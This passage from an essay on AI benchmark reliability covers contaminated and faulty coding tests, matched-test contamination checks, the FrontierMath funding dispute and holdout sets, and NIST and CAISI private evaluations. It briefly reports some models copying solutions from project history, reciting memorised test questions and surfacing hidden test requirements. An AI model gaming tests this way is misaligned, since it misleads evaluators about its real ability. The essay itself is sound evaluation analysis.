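A rerun would use the same faulty tests on a model that has memorized the same fixes. These two faults make each other worse. A model trained on code containing the name "get_annotation" can pass that task, while an equally capable model that wasn't will probably fail. A rerun would confirm the first model's lead, and running it 16 times would only measure that lead more precisely. Reproducing a developer's score doesn't help either. CAIS matched OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which OpenAI found similar faults.

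Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes dealing with faulty tests through the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a ranking would also publish task audits, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, leak checks, and a second score on any cleaned-up subset. Removing the 82 faulty tasks would make the scoring fairer, but models would still have memorized fixes for some of the remaining tasks. An evaluator needs new tasks to measure how much this raises their scores.

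### Measuring contamination with a matched test

The evaluator writes a new test as similar as possible to the old one and compares the scores. If the two are equally hard, a model that has learned the skill should do about equally well on both, while one that has partly memorised the old test should do worse on the new one.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The team worked at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers. Human writers, without help from any language model, looked at three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that took a given number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out problems on which the answers disagreed. Because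 models make more mistakes with large numbers, the team also discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k. The 1,205 problems that remained, out of 2,108, make up the new test, GSM1k.

The comparison depends on how well the two sets match, so the team tested that too. It asked people to pick out the one new problem from a set with four old ones, and they were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, which suggests that the new ones were slightly easier, if anything. Two models trained on data from before GSM8k existed also did about equally well on both sets.

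The worst models scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. With more than 1,200 problems in each test and scores near 80%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two scores is about 3 points, so the largest drops were real, but a drop of a point or two could have been chance. Even the overfitted models had learned some arithmetic, since Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

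A drop in score doesn't prove that test questions leaked into the training data. Zhang and colleagues measured how readily each model generated the GSM8k questions, which is a sign of memorisation, and found only a modest correlation (0.36) with the size of the model's drop. One of the models with the largest drops showed little sign of having memorised the GSM8k questions. Its developers may have trained it on very similar problems, or picked the version that did best on GSM8k.

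A model can also have seen a benchmark's questions and still show no drop on a matched test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it had become good enough to solve new problems of this kind. A matched test therefore shows how far a score overstates a model's skill, whatever the reason, which is usually what a reader wants to know.

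### Altered tasks and recited questions

The newest comparison of this kind tests programming agents. To make MaxxBench, published in October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a recent programming benchmark, and updated the tests to match. The following month, in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran two Chinese models on both versions of the tasks with the same scaffold. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%.

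These drops are larger than any in the arithmetic study, but the evidence is weaker. If each of the 89 tasks were attempted once and the results weren't paired by task, the 95% margin of error on each drop would be 12 to 13 points. Pairing and repeated attempts narrow that margin, so the drops are probably real. But the changes may also have made the tasks harder, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much of each drop is due to that and how much to overfitting.

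Qin and colleagues found more direct evidence in base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. They gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then often wrote out other questions from the same test that were not in the prompt, along with the correct answers. It reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8k test set and 34.6% of GPQA's main set. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 0.8% of the GSM8k set and none of the GPQA set.

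When they counted every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last among the four models tested. This penalty is probably too harsh, because ERNIE could have solved some of those questions without having seen them.

Hidden tests can leak as well. One task in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, is to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the task's instructions, its answer included four vocal ranges that appear in the hidden tests but nowhere in the task. When the model was solving tasks normally, its output included what appeared to be hidden requirements in 9 of 63 cases, compared with one case for its predecessor.

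### The replacements

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks from a wider range of projects. OpenAI had found some contamination there too, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

The next day an outsider published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The audit, which relied partly on Claude, mostly found tests that were too lenient. One task is to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests supply an email address. For another task, the benchmark's makers had copied tests that contained a bug, so a correct solution would fail.

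OpenAI later reached a similar verdict in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these to be broken, and experienced engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

By then the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 points of the top score came from broken tasks. Lenient tests, which the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark, explain part of this. Memorized solutions or cheating may explain some of the rest.

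Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in mid-June 2026 because some models were copying the solution from the project's history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. After the switch, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which got 73.

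DeepSWE avoids several of the older benchmarks' faults. According to Epoch AI, the company Datacurve had people write its 113 tasks from scratch for 91 active projects, with hand-written tests that check what a program does rather than how it is written. But Kimi K3.1 Pro already scored 83.8% on 89 of those tasks, which leaves little room for improvement, and its lower score on the altered versions suggests that 83.8% may be too high.

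OpenAI didn't name another replacement, and there are now several candidates. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, presents a test that also grades the quality of the code. Its task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tasks from private code that the company licensed from real businesses, so their solutions aren't on the public internet. The best result so far is 38.8%, for Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. The test has only ten tasks, so the margin of error could be as much as 30 points either way, however often the evaluator repeats the runs.

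ProgramBench, released in May 2026, tests whether a model can rebuild a program it can run but not read. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* soon presented a rival set of 50 tasks as fairer and more reliable than the original 200. Newer tests have clearly helped, but OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro for only months, and the others are too new to tell whether they'll do better.

### Crash tests as a model

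In May 2026, the researcher who wrote OpenAI's case against SWE-bench Verified proposed that outside evaluators run the benchmarks that developers report when they release a model. The proposal follows the example of Euro NCAP, which has published standard crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because good ratings help them sell cars. They complained at first that no car could ever get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later.

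Under the proposal, a developer would give the evaluator access to a nearly final model at least a week before release. The evaluator would run the chosen benchmarks by a standard method and commit to publishing the results on release day. Like Euro NCAP, the evaluator could update its method as long as it marked old and new results as not comparable. Evaluators would ideally be non-profits funded by developers, governments and donors. They would not depend on any single funder, and no developer would sit on their boards. In the meantime, developers could agree on a shared method and publish a joint report.

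The researcher concedes that developers may have little reason to join, since the current confusion suits them. He or she hopes that the first company to take part would look more honest than its rivals, or that governments and large customers would insist on outside tests before signing contracts.

The objection to standard scaffolds applies here too, since a fixed method can understate the ability of a model trained to work with particular tools. The proposal's solution, which resembles Epoch AI's, is to let the evaluator publish a second score using the developer's own scaffold. That seems reasonable, although it would roughly double the cost, and developers would presumably advertise the higher score.

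Standard runs would have ended the confusion over 477, 489 and 500 tasks, but they would not have repaired the faulty tests or removed memorized fixes from any model. The evaluators would therefore also have to write new tests, which the researcher suggests they could do. The comparison with cars is weakest here, because a car designed for a known crash test still protects people in that kind of crash, while a model that has memorized one bug fix is not much better at fixing the next bug. Developers would also still tell the evaluator which benchmarks to run, so selective reporting could continue.

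## FrontierMath: a private test funded by a developer

Epoch AI reruns other people's benchmarks, and in 2024 it also wrote one of its own, a private mathematics test called FrontierMath that OpenAI paid for. The public learned about the funding only on the day OpenAI announced a record score on the test.

### Hard problems with short answers

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the test on 8 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote hundreds of new, unpublished problems in fields from number theory to algebraic geometry. A specialist would typically need hours or days to solve one. Epoch AI tested six leading models, and none solved more than 2% of the problems.

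FrontierMath's problems have answers that a computer can check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula, whereas research mathematicians mostly write proofs, which take an expert to check. One published sample problem is to find a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure. The problem writers had to choose problems with answers so large or complicated that someone who hadn't done the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of guessing them. A model can reason, write Python code and run it before it submits an answer.

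Automatic checking makes the test easy to mark, but a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model solved the problem as its author intended. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone that models solved with numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Another model seems to have got much of the way through a problem by finding a 2011 paper that the problem's author didn't know about.

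It's also hard to tell how well a FrontierMath score measures general mathematical ability. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written by a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, tested OpenAI's o3-mini on Hungarian school competition problems that require proofs. The model did about as well as the country's best 13- or 14-year-olds, although OpenAI had reported that it solved 32% of FrontierMath.

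### Who knew about the money

The November announcement didn't mention OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI presented its new model o3 and said it had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch AI posted the fifth version of its paper on the test, which now thanked OpenAI for "their support in creating the benchmark", as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts.

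In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's funding. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and the contractor said most of them believed only Epoch AI would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. He said Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but not which one, and that it should have pushed harder for permission to be open.

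Epoch AI gave a fuller account later that month in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It said its contract required OpenAI's permission before it could publicly disclose the company's involvement, and that it asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. This explains why the public didn't hear about OpenAI for six weeks. But the contract never stopped Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, so it doesn't explain why many of them didn't know.

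### What OpenAI owned and could see

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns all of them. Under the terms that Epoch AI published in January 2025, OpenAI could see every problem and every solution, except for the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50 problems. Epoch AI may test any developer's models on the problems and publish the results without OpenAI's approval. It may not show the problems or solutions to anyone else unless OpenAI agrees in writing. (The investor Nat Friedman paid for an earlier pilot.)

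OpenAI therefore could not veto scores, but it controlled when the public learned who had funded the benchmark. It could also try each experimental model on hundreds of very hard problems, while its competitors Google and Anthropic had to wait for Epoch AI to test theirs.

The agreement about training was only verbal. In Meyer (2025), *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Besiroglu describes it as a promise that OpenAI would not use the materials "in model training". He doesn't describe it as covering other uses, such as measuring unfinished models and keeping whichever training method scored best. A developer can do that without training on the problems, but repeating it often enough will still make its final score somewhat too high. Epoch AI didn't mention the promise in its clarification later that month.

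Effective Altruism Forum user bruce quotes a broader denial by an OpenAI employee. The employee said that OpenAI hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all", had downloaded it only long after finalizing the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version. If accurate, this account rules out both problems for o3, but outsiders can't check it, and it doesn't cover later models.

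### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI published its own FrontierMath result for the model, about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, took the difference between this and OpenAI's result as a reason to scrutinise benchmarks closely.

The 15-point gap is too large to be luck. OpenAI seems to have used a version of the test with 180 problems, and Epoch AI used one with 290, which would make the standard error of the difference between the two scores about 3.7 points.

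Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons why OpenAI's results were higher. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, let the model use more compute on each problem, or benefited from the different set of problems. The change in problems can't explain the whole gap. If the 290 problems included the earlier 180, o3 would still have scored about 16% after failing every added problem.

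Computing power probably explains much more. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that when OpenAI announced the score, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said o3 had passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used far more computation per problem than usual. Epoch AI raised its limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, in November 2025, after models increasingly ran out, so its run of o3 in April presumably stopped at about 100,000.

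The version of o3 used for the December score most likely also had more computing power than the one OpenAI released, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

OpenAI's smaller o3-mini scored 32% in OpenAI's run and 11% in Epoch AI's, an even larger gap. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, read o3-mini's reasoning from the high-scoring run. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, he described it as extremely long, with the model often catching its own mistakes and starting again. He also noted that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each included a second score of 10% or less. OpenAI had already published a result for o3 close to the one Epoch AI later got, but the higher score received the attention.

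The lower score is, if anything, mild evidence against the most serious kind of cheating, although people sometimes treat it as evidence that OpenAI cheated. OpenAI already had most of the solutions to the problems Epoch AI used in April, and a model that had memorised them could still reproduce them when another evaluator ran it. Yet the released o3 solved only about one problem in ten. This doesn't rule out cheating with the December version, which may have been a different model, but the two scores can differ this much without any leak.

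OpenAI's presentation of the score is easier to criticise. Its chart compared o3's 25.2% with a previous best of 2%, but other models had achieved that 2% in Epoch AI's set-up, not OpenAI's. A reader would reasonably have concluded that o3 was about twelve times as good. Glazer was "pretty sure" that the public could not get the higher score from the released version of o3-mini.

### What a 50-problem holdout set can detect

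To check for leaks, Epoch AI planned to withhold the solutions to 50 randomly chosen problems and compare a model's score on them with its score on the rest. This set didn't exist yet when OpenAI announced o3. Besiroglu's first reply to the contractor suggested that it did, and Glazer had to explain that Epoch AI was still working on it.

Fifty problems can reveal only a large leak. If a model's true score is 25%, the standard error on 50 problems is √(0.25 × 0.75/50), or about 6 points, so only gaps above roughly 12 points can be distinguished from chance. The score on the other 250 problems has a standard error of 2.7 points, which raises the threshold to about 13.

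Suppose that o3 could really solve only 10% of the problems but had memorized enough answers to score 25% on the visible ones. A holdout set would probably expose that. If its true score were 20%, the gap would be only 5 points, and the check would usually miss it. Enlarging the holdout set wouldn't help much, because even with unlimited hidden problems, the 250 visible ones would leave a margin of error of more than 5 points.

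The economist Paul Romer objected to the design itself in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. OpenAI could read the 50 problems but didn't have the solutions, and Romer pointed out that it could pay mathematicians to solve them. Nothing in the public record suggests that OpenAI did this, but the objection is sound because a holdout set is meant to work even if the developer isn't honest.

Epoch AI did better with Tier 4, an extra set of 50 even harder problems that OpenAI also commissioned. Two are public. OpenAI has the problems and solutions for 28 of the other 48. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI withholds both the problems and the solutions for the remaining 20. Some exposure is unavoidable, since Epoch AI has to send the problems to OpenAI's computers to test OpenAI's models. For GPT-5.2 Pro, it typed them into the ChatGPT website because the API kept timing out.

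Epoch AI has published results for several OpenAI models on both parts of the test. The figures for GPT-5.4 Pro come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The first 300 problems make up Tiers 1–3, and ten of them are public.

| Model | Part of the test | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch AI withholds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two attempts combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
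| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Only the last row suggests a leak, and its 10-point gap is within the margin of error of about 15 points. On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never received. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro's results gave "no evidence of over-fitting".

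That conclusion is fair, but the Tier 4 results also suggest that the two parts aren't equally hard. If they were, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The three models tried the same problems, so one unlucky split could still explain the repeated pattern. But if the withheld problems are easier, the comparison could miss a moderate leak, because memorised answers to the harder problems would only narrow the gap between the two scores.

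Epoch AI could correct for this by comparing results from other developers' models, which have seen neither part. If Google's and Anthropic's models also show this gap, the withheld problems are easier, and the difference between their gap and that of OpenAI's models would be a better measure of leakage.

### Was the money worth it?

Epoch AI's main defence is that a test like this is expensive. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI, which also provided technical expertise. Without that money, FrontierMath might have been much smaller or might not have existed, in which case there would have been no independent score to compare with OpenAI's 25%.

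Glazer thought o3's score was genuine and that OpenAI had no reason to lie about it, but he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model itself. Romer replied that this reasoning about incentives works in science, where a proven liar loses a career, but that a technology company racing to dominate a market may benefit from a false claim even if it is exposed within months, because customers will have nowhere else to go by then.

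Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI assess o3 independently, but Epoch AI published its own score of 10% within three months. The result embarrassed OpenAI, which had paid for the test, so the right to publish without approval mattered in practice.

The defence is much weaker for the other terms. Paying for a test doesn't require a developer to own it, read the solutions or keep its involvement quiet. OpenAI could have paid for the same problems and received only its models' scores, which is all its competitors received. It might have refused those terms, but Epoch AI could still have told the mathematicians what they were contributing to, especially since some of them might have declined.

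### What Epoch AI changed

In January 2025, Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to their work before they took part. It also promised to disclose such arrangements publicly without being asked, and it contacted existing contributors individually.

Epoch AI's public disclosures have improved a great deal. It added a conflict-of-interest statement to the original announcement, and it now states on its results pages that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it. Its posts about OpenAI's models usually give the exact number of problems and solutions that OpenAI has. It also disclosed that xAI paid for a run of its Grok 4 model. The promise to contributors is harder for outsiders to check because Epoch AI's conversations with them are private.

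The contracts changed less. OpenAI gets fewer of the Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI keeps the rest entirely to itself, which answers part of Romer's objection. But OpenAI paid for Tier 4 and can still see some of its private problems, while its competitors can't see any.

Epoch AI took a different approach in January 2026. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* presents 14 problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and states at the top that a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the work. Anyone can read the problems. Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check solutions, and has committed to offering it on uniform terms and never exclusively. Developers may still become paying customers, so a financial tie remains possible, but under those terms no developer can buy an advantage over the others.

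### Errors in two problems out of five

Privacy also made mistakes harder to find. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues had experts review every problem, checked a random sample a second time and estimated that about 1 in 20 problems contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

The final share of problems with errors was higher still, at 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June 2026 that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The original estimate of the error rate was therefore too low by a factor of about eight, even though experts had reviewed every problem.

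It isn't surprising that the experts missed so much, since each problem needed a specialist and very few people were allowed to see the problems. Even publication didn't always expose errors quickly. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* identified a meaningless formula that had been in the first of the published sample problems for about four months. Noticing it took about five minutes. By early 2025 Glazer was wondering whether keeping FrontierMath private was worth the trouble, and suggested testing models on a new set of problems each month and then publishing the set.

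Many of these errors would have lowered scores, since a model could be marked wrong for a right answer. When Epoch AI corrected two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, it had to raise the scores of several OpenAI models. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved at least once by some model, and estimated that even unlimited attempts would probably leave the total below 70%. Faulty problems presumably account for part of that apparent limit.

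Errors in the answer key can help detect leaks. If a model gives an incorrect official answer that is hard to guess, it has either made the same mistake as the problem's author or seen the key. Epoch AI could look for such matches in its records of old runs, and this check wouldn't depend on the size of the holdout set.

### Scores in late 2026

Tier 4 is now nearly saturated. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 97.6% on the corrected version. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both scored 87.8%, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 73.2%. The private part of Tier 4 now has only 41 problems, so these scores correspond to 40, 36, 34 and 30 correct answers.

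When a test has so few problems, correcting the results on a few of them can change a score by several percentage points. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) tracked changes to OpenAI's launch page. In one comparison, Fable 5.1's score fell from 87.8% to 78% between 2:23 and 5:17 p.m. on launch day, then rose to 83% the next day. The figures match the Tier 4 results, where the changes would amount to four problems lost and two regained. OpenAI's page later listed 87.8% again. A company spokesperson had described adjustments between a draft and the final version as normal, but these changes came after publication and mostly affected a competitor.

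A leak is unlikely to explain GPT-6 Astra's score. Epoch AI withheld 20 Tier 4 problems from OpenAI before the correction, which removed seven problems from the whole tier. If the arrangement hasn't changed, at least 13 are still withheld, and GPT-6 Astra must have solved at least 12 of those because it failed only one problem in total. Epoch AI presumably ran at least that part of the test, since OpenAI doesn't have the problems. OpenAI's announcement also quotes Epoch AI's Greg Burnham, who called the moment the "end of one era, start of another".

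Epoch AI had released a harder test two days before that announcement. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that nobody had settled by August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem.

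The conjectures are public and had no known solutions, so there was no answer key that a developer could buy or an author could get wrong. Someone could still mistranslate a conjecture into Lean, and solutions become public once anyone finds them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. If a model is trained after a solution appears, Epoch AI can drop that problem and compare every model on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair, but the test could lose a quarter of its problems after less than three months.

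## NIST's face recognition and DeepSeek tests: secret questions with a public method

OpenAI could read most of FrontierMath because it had paid for the test. By contrast, NIST, the US standards agency, has long tested face recognition software on photographs that the developers never see. Companies submit their software to its Face Recognition Vendor Test, and NIST publishes its method and the results. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now tests Chinese language models partly on secret questions of its own.

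### How the face recognition tests work

Face recognition software scores how similar the faces in two photographs are and reports a match if the score is above a chosen threshold. It can wrongly match two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false non-match). Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches, so a company could make either figure look good by letting the other get worse. A fair comparison sets each product's threshold to give the same false match rate, then compares their false non-match rates.

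The acceptable error rate depends on the job, and NIST runs separate tests for different jobs. In one, the product compares two photographs, as a passport gate does. In another, it searches for one face in a large collection. With a false match rate of one in a million, a passport gate would accept about one impostor in a million, but a search of ten million photographs would return about ten wrong people.

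Truong and colleagues describe the 2006 round, in which NIST tested every vendor's software on the same photographs and in the same computing environment. NIST often keeps the photographs secret even after a round ends. Companies send their software to NIST and don't receive the photographs, which prevents leakage. They get back only error rates, which reveal almost nothing about any one photograph. A company could submit many versions and keep the one with the best score, but that would be a slow way to fit a product to the test.

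### Why people trust results they can't check

Truong and colleagues say NIST earned its reputation because it is a government institute with no commercial stake in the outcome, uses standard measures, and lets any vendor take part. They also credit its reports for analysing errors, including differences between demographic groups, and note that researchers and the agencies that rely on the results scrutinise its methods.

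Competition probably helps too, because companies and buyers can check NIST's scores without access to the secret photographs. A company knows how well its product does on its own photographs and has good reason to complain if NIST's score looks too low. Agencies that buy the product find out whether it works.

Outsiders can read the protocol, judge whether the measures suit the purpose and compare one round with the next. They can't confirm that NIST labelled the photographs correctly, that it gave every vendor the same help with software faults, or that nobody leaked the photographs. Labelling faces is fairly simple, since two photographs either show the same person or don't. Labelling test questions for language models is much harder, as the errors in FrontierMath showed.

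### Private questions and a public design

Truong and colleagues recommend making a test's design public but keeping its content, including the scoring rules, private. Their argument draws partly on an economic model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, in which an employer rewards a worker on several measures without revealing how much each will count. A worker who dislikes risk then spreads effort over all of them. Similarly, a developer that doesn't know the questions would have to improve its AI model across the whole subject. The economic result depends on assumptions, including that the worker knows more than the employer about which measures are easiest to do well on. Truong and colleagues accept that openness can work better when people respond to it by improving instead of gaming the test.

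Outsiders can judge the SAT without seeing its questions because its publisher, the College Board, releases studies of how well scores predict university grades, up to the fourth year. Evaluators of AI models rarely have a later outcome, like grades, to check benchmark scores against.

Stanford publishes almost everything in HELM, its suite of 42 kinds of task, including the prompts, replies and scoring code. Anyone can therefore check it for mistakes, but developers can also train their models on it. Stanford withholds some medical questions to protect patients.

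Scale AI keeps the questions for its SEAL leaderboards secret and excludes models that may already have seen them. But it also sells training data to developers, and that data could resemble SEAL's questions even if nobody copied them. Scale AI also agreed to develop tests with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Under the agreement, developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute, which allows the selective reporting that outside tests are supposed to prevent.

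Truong and colleagues admit that none of these cases fully matches the recommendation. They rate even the design of NIST's face test as only moderately public, because outsiders can see little of the specific tasks.

A public design also helps developers prepare for the test, even though keeping the questions secret prevents memorisation. If developers know that the test involves translating programs from one programming language to another, they can train a model on thousands of translations. The model's score is then misleading if the training improved only its translation and not its programming in general. The evaluator could publish some retired questions or let a second organisation inspect the live ones, so that outsiders can estimate how many answers in the key are wrong.

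### Testing models on the developer's servers

Face recognition companies hand over their software for testing, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't normally hand over their best models, so the evaluator has to send its questions to the companies. Truong and colleagues point out that this makes secrecy harder for AI tests than for the SAT, because a company can store every question, while a student may remember only a few.

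ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, shows one way to limit the damage. Each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, contains a few pairs of coloured grids. The model must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Some puzzles are public for anyone to practise on, but the foundation keeps two sets of 120 puzzles hidden. It uses one, the semi-private set, to test commercial models through their developers' servers, so a few companies may have seen those puzzles. The other, the private set, decides the final ranking in a contest on Kaggle. Entrants submit programs that run without internet access, which is close to how NIST tests face recognition.

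Comparing a model's scores on the two hidden sets could reveal a leak. But to run a commercial model on the private set, the foundation would have to send those puzzles to the developer too, so it can't safely use this check on commercial models, where it is most needed.

The usual remedy is a no-retention agreement, in which the company promises not to store the questions or train on them. This makes accidental training less likely and gives the evaluator a contract to enforce, but outsiders can't check whether the company deleted the questions. Withholding the answers adds little protection for ARC-AGI, because its puzzles are meant to be easy for people and an employee could probably solve 120 of them in a few days. Evaluators can also replace their questions regularly, but they then have to show that the new ones are equally hard.

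Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, avoid this problem because the evaluator can run them on its own computers without the questions leaving them. Most leading Chinese developers release their weights, so CAISI can test their models much as NIST tests face recognition software.

### The evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of this kind on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. CAISI found the best American model ahead on almost every test, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.

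In December 2025, CAISI added Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and published scores on eight tests. All eight are public, although CAISI put together the two mathematics tests from competition questions.

| Public test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 65.6% | 66.7% | 36.7% | 50.5% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 73.5% | 46.9% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
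| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0% | 66.7% | 54.8% | 56.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8% | 90.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9% | 78.8% | 79.3% | 83.8% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | 93.1% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9% | 66.7% | 77.6% | 84.3% |

Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost 14 points higher than DeepSeek V3.1 on CVE-Bench, and it beat every American model in the table on SMT 2025. CAISI's summary understated these results, calling Kimi only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cybersecurity and mathematics.

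The May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro allows a more direct comparison of public and private tests. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks and described two as "held-out and uncontaminated": the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 and its own PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) kept all of these benchmarks except ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

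The table combines results from the two evaluations, rounded to whole percentages. CAISI also built CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking puzzles, but its July report lists the test as public.

| Test | Access | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Private | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 | 42 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 79 | 63 | – | 46 | – |
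| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 | 39 |
| ExploitBench | Public | 41 | – | – | – | 21 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 75 |
| FrontierScience | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 91 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Public | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Public | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 | 98 |

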